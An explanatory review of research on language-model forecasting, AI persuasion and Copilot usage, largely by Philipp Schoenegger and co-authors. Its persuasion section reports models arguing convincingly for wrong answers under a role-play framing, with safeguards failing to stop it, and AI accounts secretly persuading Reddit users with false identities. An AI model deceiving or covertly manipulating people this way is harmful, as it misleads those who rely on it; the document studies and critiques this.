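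An invented example shows how the average of two forecasts can beat both. Suppose that a model gives one event an 80% chance and another 40%, that the crowd gives them 40% and 80%, and that both events happen. The model scores 0.04 and 0.36, and the crowd scores 0.36 and 0.04, so each averages 0.20. The average forecast is 60% for both events, which scores 0.16. If the model moves only a quarter of the way towards the crowd, its forecasts become 70% and 50%, which score 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.17. Moving three-quarters of the way also gives 0.17. When two forecasters are about equally good, a simple average is hard to beat, and a model that decides case by case how far to move can easily do worse.

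The differences between revising and averaging were small, and probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The researchers treated each model's 93 forecasts as independent, although they came from three runs on each of 31 questions. Averaging is still useful in practice, because it takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on a model's judgement about whom to trust.

### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

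The experiment with the biased assistant showed that instructions can make a model's forecasts much worse. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) examines whether instructions can also improve forecasts. Schoenegger wrote the paper with Cameron Jones of UC San Diego, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a psychologist at the Wharton School. Wharton's AI and analytics programme paid for the research.

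They gave 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The answers became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added or changed something. Some of these changes, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, came from research on language models, and others, such as starting from a base rate, came from research on human forecasters.

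In the main preregistered analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, no prompt significantly improved forecasts, and two made them worse. Prompting the model to start with a prior probability and update it by Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.030. Prompting it to propose several answers, evaluate them and select the best worsened the score by 0.033. These are large effects for models whose average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, not far below the no-information baseline of 0.25.

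A simpler analysis, also preregistered, found small benefits from three prompts:

- asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur (an improvement of 0.019)
- asking for the base rate first (0.016)
- asking the model to state a general principle before answering (0.015)

The abstract reports "slight benefits" from base rates, but the evidence for them comes from the less robust of the two tests. Offering the model a tip or telling it that the forecast mattered to the user's career made no significant difference. Neither did asking it to act as a superforecaster, as Schoenegger had done in both tournaments.

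In a second study, the researchers tried 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the more promising ones, prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and prompts from earlier forecasting papers. They also added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Again, no prompt reliably helped. The only significant effect in the main analysis came from a prompt written by superforecasters, which made forecasts worse. The prompt asked the model to think of related events, estimate how each would change the odds, and combine the results.

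Bayesian reasoning is sound advice for people, but prompting models to use it made their forecasts worse. The authors suspect that the models imitated the form of the calculation without doing the reasoning. The forecasts also became bolder, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 under the control prompt. Boldness without better information worsens Brier scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder without making them worse.

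A prompt also can't supply missing facts. One question was whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than a week earlier, and rewording the prompt can't give a model that information. The study is good evidence that rewording achieves little when the model is given only the question. It is weaker evidence about today's forecasting bots, whose instructions also control what they search for and how they check what they find.

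### Learning from ranked forecasts

Schoenegger and his co-authors concluded from the prompting study that larger gains would probably need other methods, such as better access to information or further training. He was already working on training with Benjamin Turtel and Danny Franklin of Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own method for generating forecasting questions.

In their first paper, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used two small models, Phi-4 and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1. Each has 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They trained the models on questions that closed between July and mid-December 2024, and tested them on 2,300 that closed between 25 December and late January.

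The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a summary of news from before the outcome, then writes out its reasoning and a probability.
2. It answers again, up to four more times, until it gives a different probability. The researchers drop the question if it never does. This left 9,427 pairs of answers.
3. Once the outcome is known, a program ranks the two answers by which was closer. If the event did not happen, 4% ranks above 8%.
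4. A technique called direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to make the higher-ranked answer, including its reasoning, more likely than the other.

No person has to write or grade any reasoning. The researchers also trained control versions with randomly shuffled rankings, because the models might improve just from exposure to recent news in the training material.

Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200, compared with 0.214 for its control. DeepSeek's improved from 0.212 to 0.197, while its control stayed at 0.212. Both trained models scored significantly better than their controls, which shows that training on the outcomes themselves improved their forecasts. Their scores were also close to the 0.196 of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

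However, the ranking records only which forecast was closer, not by how much. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's two answers are 70% and 95%. The event will happen seven times in ten, and each time 95% will rank higher. Yet 95% is the worse forecast, with an expected Brier score of 0.27 against 0.21. Training on this ranking can therefore make a model overconfident. This may have happened to the trained DeepSeek model, which made more near-perfect forecasts (33% of questions, up from 23%) but also slightly more very bad ones (8.5%, up from 7.5%).

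### Reinforcement learning from real outcomes

The second method uses the size of the error. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, worked with the same DeepSeek model. Their co-authors were Schoenegger, Kris Skotheim of Lightning Rod Labs and Luke Hewitt of Stanford. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned more. The reward here was the negative of the Brier score:

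reward = −(forecast − outcome)²

For each question, the researchers picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model made several forecasts, and the outcome determined their rewards. It saw the questions in date order and only once each, since a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes.

The standard algorithm, GRPO, caused a problem because it can give small and large errors the same weight. It subtracts the average reward for a question from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 5% and 10% earn rewards of −0.0025 and −0.01, while forecasts of 50% and 100% earn −0.25 and −1. The gap between the second pair of rewards is 100 times larger, but after the division both pairs become +1 and −1.

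A model trained this way gave extreme forecasts, below 10% or above 90%, on 39% of questions, and many were exactly 0 or 1. It gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event, although it had described this as only extremely unlikely in its reasoning. When the researchers removed the division, extreme forecasts fell to 8%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese in mid-sentence, so they added penalties for both. They also tried another algorithm, ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward and does not divide.

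They trained first on 10,000 Polymarket questions and then on a larger set that added 90,000 or 100,000 questions (the paper gives both figures) from Lightning Rod Labs' automatic generator. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Lower values are better in both columns.

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After ReMax training, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
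| After GRPO training without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax version was significantly more accurate than o1, a far larger model, though part of its lead may come from combining seven runs. The improvement in calibration is more striking, because most of the models in Schoenegger's tournament had been poorly calibrated. The market was still much more accurate than any of the models.

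The researchers also simulated a one-share bet on every question, buying when the model's probability was above the market price and betting against the event when it was below. The ReMax model made $52 on bets that cost $433, and o1 made $39. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still profit if it errs on different questions. Almost all the gain came from questions where the market was unsure, at 40% to 60%. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. The simulation assumed that someone would accept every bet at the quoted price plus one cent.

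Both papers tested the models on events that had already happened, an approach Schoenegger had avoided in his tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such tests are error-prone because information about the outcome can leak into the material given to the model. The second paper took more care over this than the first. Its test set included only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when the researchers built it. Questions with later closing dates would have been available only if they had ended early, often because the event had happened, so including them would have tilted the test set towards "yes". The researchers also used another model to flag questions whose news stories contained information from after the forecast date, and removed those questions.

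Lightning Rod Labs also had a commercial interest in good results, because they advertise its question generator. The company employed two of the first paper's three authors and three of the second paper's five. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the larger experiment because the generator is proprietary, but they can repeat the part that used only Polymarket questions, which by itself lowered the Brier score to 0.199.

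Later researchers have built on the approach. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), Jeen and colleagues used a Brier reward to train a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 past questions, and its performance on a Metaculus benchmark improved notably. Searching well is a large part of human forecasting, but *FutureWorld* points out that a model trained with Turtel's method reads news that someone else has collected and never learns to search for its own.

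### People forecasting with AI in 2026

The 2026 evidence on whether AI still helps people to forecast is thinner and less encouraging than the 2023 experiment. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites a business strategy experiment by Kanis and colleagues, in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a problem but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially under time pressure. The paper also cites work showing that an assistant's design affects whether people examine its advice critically or just hand over the task. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* mentions a preliminary pilot in which teams of people and AI did better when the people had collaborative traits.

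Schoenegger and his co-authors had warned that their result might not last. They compared forecasting to chess, where people were much stronger than computers until about 1994, could still make a key difference when working with them for another ten years, and then fell far behind. The best bots are now roughly level with professional forecasters, so it now matters whether people improve a model's forecasts, as well as whether the model improves theirs.

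Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which would suit the company's business. The survey offers some independent support, noting that a weaker forecaster whose mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested combinations of human and model judgements on a neuroscience forecasting task where language models outperformed human experts. Adding a person to a team of models always improved the result when the formula for combining judgements gave more weight to confident ones, but not always when it ignored confidence. The models were versions of Llama 2, which are far weaker than today's best systems, so a person may have less to add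 now.

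## What has he found about AI persuasion and the use of chatbots?

In the forecasting experiment, Schoenegger studied chatbots as advisers. In his next large study, they had to persuade people to choose a particular answer, whether or not it was right. He and his co-authors released it in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The bibliography *Philipp Schoenegger* lists him as the first of the paper's 40 authors. The preprint now has a second experiment, a more limited claim and a new title, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025).

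### Right answers and wrong ones

In February 2025 the researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States, some to take an online quiz and others to try to influence the quiz takers. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from three sets. One set was ordinary trivia. In another, the wrong answer was made up, such as a civilisation called the Shiamesh. The third was about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer then than on the day of the quiz, so nobody could look up the answers.

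One group of 180 people took the quiz alone. About 350 discussed each question with a human persuader, and about 350 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Persuaders knew which answer was right, except on questions about the future. For those, they saw only the recent trend, and the researchers counted its continuation as the right answer when measuring persuasion. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the partner's input might not help.

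Everyone earned £5. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders, about one in seven, got another £10. The most accurate quiz takers could also win an extra £10, which gave them a reason to resist bad advice.

| | With Claude | With a human persuader | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | 89% | 85% | – |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 46% | 35% | – |
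| Correct answers under truthful persuasion | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Correct answers under deceptive persuasion | 55% | 62% | 70% |

Claude was significantly more persuasive than humans, both when steering people toward correct answers and when steering them toward incorrect ones. The bottom two rows better show how much difference a persuader made, because people working alone already got 30% of the answers wrong. Some of those who seemed to follow a deceptive persuader would have made the same mistake unaided. By this measure, Claude's deception lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and human deception lowered it by 8.

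Claude's lead when arguing for the right answer is less secure. It fell to under three points and was no longer significant when the researchers dropped 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly. Its lead in deception stayed at about ten points.

Another worrying result is that the conversations made people more confident in their answers without making them right more often. Persuaders argued for the right answer about half the time, so their good and bad effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Averaging the two accuracy figures gives 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, about the same as for people working alone. Yet average confidence was 79% with Claude, 75% with a human and 67% alone.

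For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 559 people and used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. They replaced the questions about the future with questions on personal finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one.

This experiment had no new human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the people from the first experiment, on the two sets of questions used in both. They found DeepSeek significantly more persuasive only when it argued for wrong answers (35% against 28%), which explains the "when" in the new title. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign quiz takers to DeepSeek or a person.

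### Conviction or sheer volume?

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans' success rate stayed level. Almost all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards, apparently because they had learned to discount it. Claude's success did not depend on passing for human, since 91% of its partners recognised it as an AI.

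To explain Claude's advantage, Schoenegger and his co-authors analysed the chats. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", and more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely". They concluded that models persuade partly by expressing more conviction, because people tend to treat confident speakers as knowledgeable.

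They tested this with a mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates: how much more of a feature Claude's messages contained, and how strongly that feature was associated with compliance. For maximizers, the product was about 1.5 points, a fifth of Claude's overall lead of 7.6 points. For the number of words, it was 6.5 points, which would be most of the lead, but this estimate was very imprecise and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed several features together. Both results are correlational because the researchers didn't randomly vary Claude's style. The data therefore suggest that conviction explains a small part of the lead, but they don't establish whether message length explains a large part.

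Schoenegger and his co-authors call for stronger guardrails against deceptive persuasion and for teaching people how models generate persuasive text. In an earlier version, they also asked regulators to consider how to monitor and limit mass persuasion by AI. They point out that the models' existing safeguards did not stop them from misleading people, even without a "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get round those safeguards).

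However, the researchers had told the models that the quiz was a role-playing game, that the partner had consented and that lying was fine. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether Claude would deceive people who had not agreed to it. A malicious user could tell a model the same story, though.

### Expert persuaders

Earlier comparisons of models and people had produced conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to differences in context. One obvious difference is how skilled the human persuaders are, and Schoenegger's were ordinary online participants.

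Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the models against much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Two of the co-authors, Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin, had also worked on the 2025 paper. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

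| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI beat the debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. It won even though they chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and were competing for a top prize of £1,000.

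Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how their past conversations had gone and what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters improved by one point, which was not significant. The AI's lead over them narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human speed and length. It normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

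They attribute the advantage to the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across the groups of people and models, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and accuracy mattered much less than the number of claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the conviction explanation from the 2025 paper and found no support for it. Their models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce the AI's lead. This counts strongly against conviction as a general explanation. Conviction might still matter in a quiz, where a chat lasts two or three minutes and a question such as who painted *The Scream* leaves little to discuss. The models in the 2026 study also had instructions to persuade by providing information. Still, the volume explanation fits both studies,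 since Claude wrote five times as much as its human rivals in the 2025 study.

People's defences against persuasion also seem to depend on what they already know. Quiz takers grew wary of Claude after it argued against an answer they were sure of. In the policy discussions, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

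### Effects outside the laboratory

Schoenegger and his co-authors had not measured how long the effects lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

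They also tested whether the AI could change behaviour. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

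Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI wins such contests but doubts that it out-persuades professionals outside the lab. Using a broader definition of persuasion that includes building relationships and moving mass audiences, Linch places current AI between the typical person and the typical professional, mainly because AI persuasion seems to have had far less visible influence than would be expected from professional-level skill. Linch also objects that decisions about pennies may not carry over to real donations.

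The two positions can be reconciled, because an experiment measures the effect of one conversation, while real-world influence also depends on how many people have such conversations and how often. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study.

A lack of visible influence is also weak evidence that AI can't persuade people, because small shifts in opinion are hard to trace to a cause. Linch mentions one test outside the laboratory that suggests it can. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum, and those accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Many people criticised the experiment as unethical, and the accounts sometimes used false identities, such as that of a rape victim.

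### What people use Copilot for

How much influence chatbots have also depends on what people use them for. Schoenegger has studied this question at Microsoft AI. He is one of 12 authors of *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the company's report on the use of Copilot, and one of 18 authors of a later study on health, so the conclusions are not his alone. Both papers give his affiliation but no job title. The first author of both is Beatriz Costa-Gomes, a different person from Miguel Costa-Gomes, who supervised Schoenegger's thesis. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is also an author of both.

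The usage report covers 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, a random sample of about 144,000 a day that excludes business and educational accounts. Software removed personal details from the conversations, which no researcher read. Automatic classifiers then gave each conversation a topic, such as "Health and Fitness", and an intent, such as searching for information or getting advice.

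On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour of the day and in every month. On desktop computers, work and careers overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends. Conversations about relationships jumped on Valentine's Day, and religion and philosophy rose in the rankings late at night.

The results rank the topics without giving their shares, so they don't show how far ahead health was. The ranks also depend on how finely the researchers divided the topics. Games, entertainment, books and hobbies were separate categories, and a single leisure category might have ranked much higher.

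Schoenegger and his co-authors describe Copilot as a "confidant" on the phone and infer that users increasingly trust it, which goes further than their data. In health conversations on phones, users most often looked for information, as people have long done with search engines. Counting topics doesn't show whether users trusted the answers.

The results also may not apply to other chatbots. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about half of Claude use concerned computing and technology, though that analysis focused on work.

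### Health questions

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 that the classifier had labelled as health-related. A language model wrote a short English summary of each, without the user's own words. A second classifier sorted the conversations into categories that Microsoft's clinical scientists had designed, and recorded whom each question was about. Another model then grouped the summaries within each category by theme.

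| Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic work | 11.6% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| Existing conditions and their care | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and costs | 2.7% |
| Fitness apps and devices | 0.4% |

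Nearly one in five conversations are about symptoms or existing conditions. The authors think the true share of personal questions is higher, because many people who ask how a drug works may be taking it. This is plausible, but students and curious people ask such questions too. The authors also report that a "substantial share" of questions concerned getting through the healthcare system, although finding care and dealing with insurance together make up less than 6%.

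About one in seven questions on symptoms or conditions were about someone other than the user, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. Of the conversations on emotional wellbeing, 72% were about the user, and in another 13% the classifier could not identify the person concerned.

In the hourly charts, questions about symptoms, conditions and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night, while the share for research and paperwork fell. The authors suggest that this may be partly because healthcare is hardest to reach at those hours, and that people may also have more time to reflect in the evening. The share of personal questions would rise at night even if their number stayed the same, because people stop doing paperwork.

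Clinical scientists checked the health classifier by labelling a sample of conversations. The authors report that these labels agreed with the classifier's, but their description of the check does not say how often. All the processing took place on Microsoft's systems, so outsiders cannot easily repeat it. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it uses such findings to design its health products.

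More importantly, neither study measured what happened after the conversations. The classifiers recorded that someone asked about a symptom, but not whether Copilot's answer was correct or whether the person saw a doctor. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite research in which people who used a language model were sometimes no better than a control group at identifying a condition and choosing what to do. Schoenegger's quiz takers became more confident after talking to Claude without becoming more accurate overall, and the Copilot data cannot show whether the same happens to people who ask about their health.
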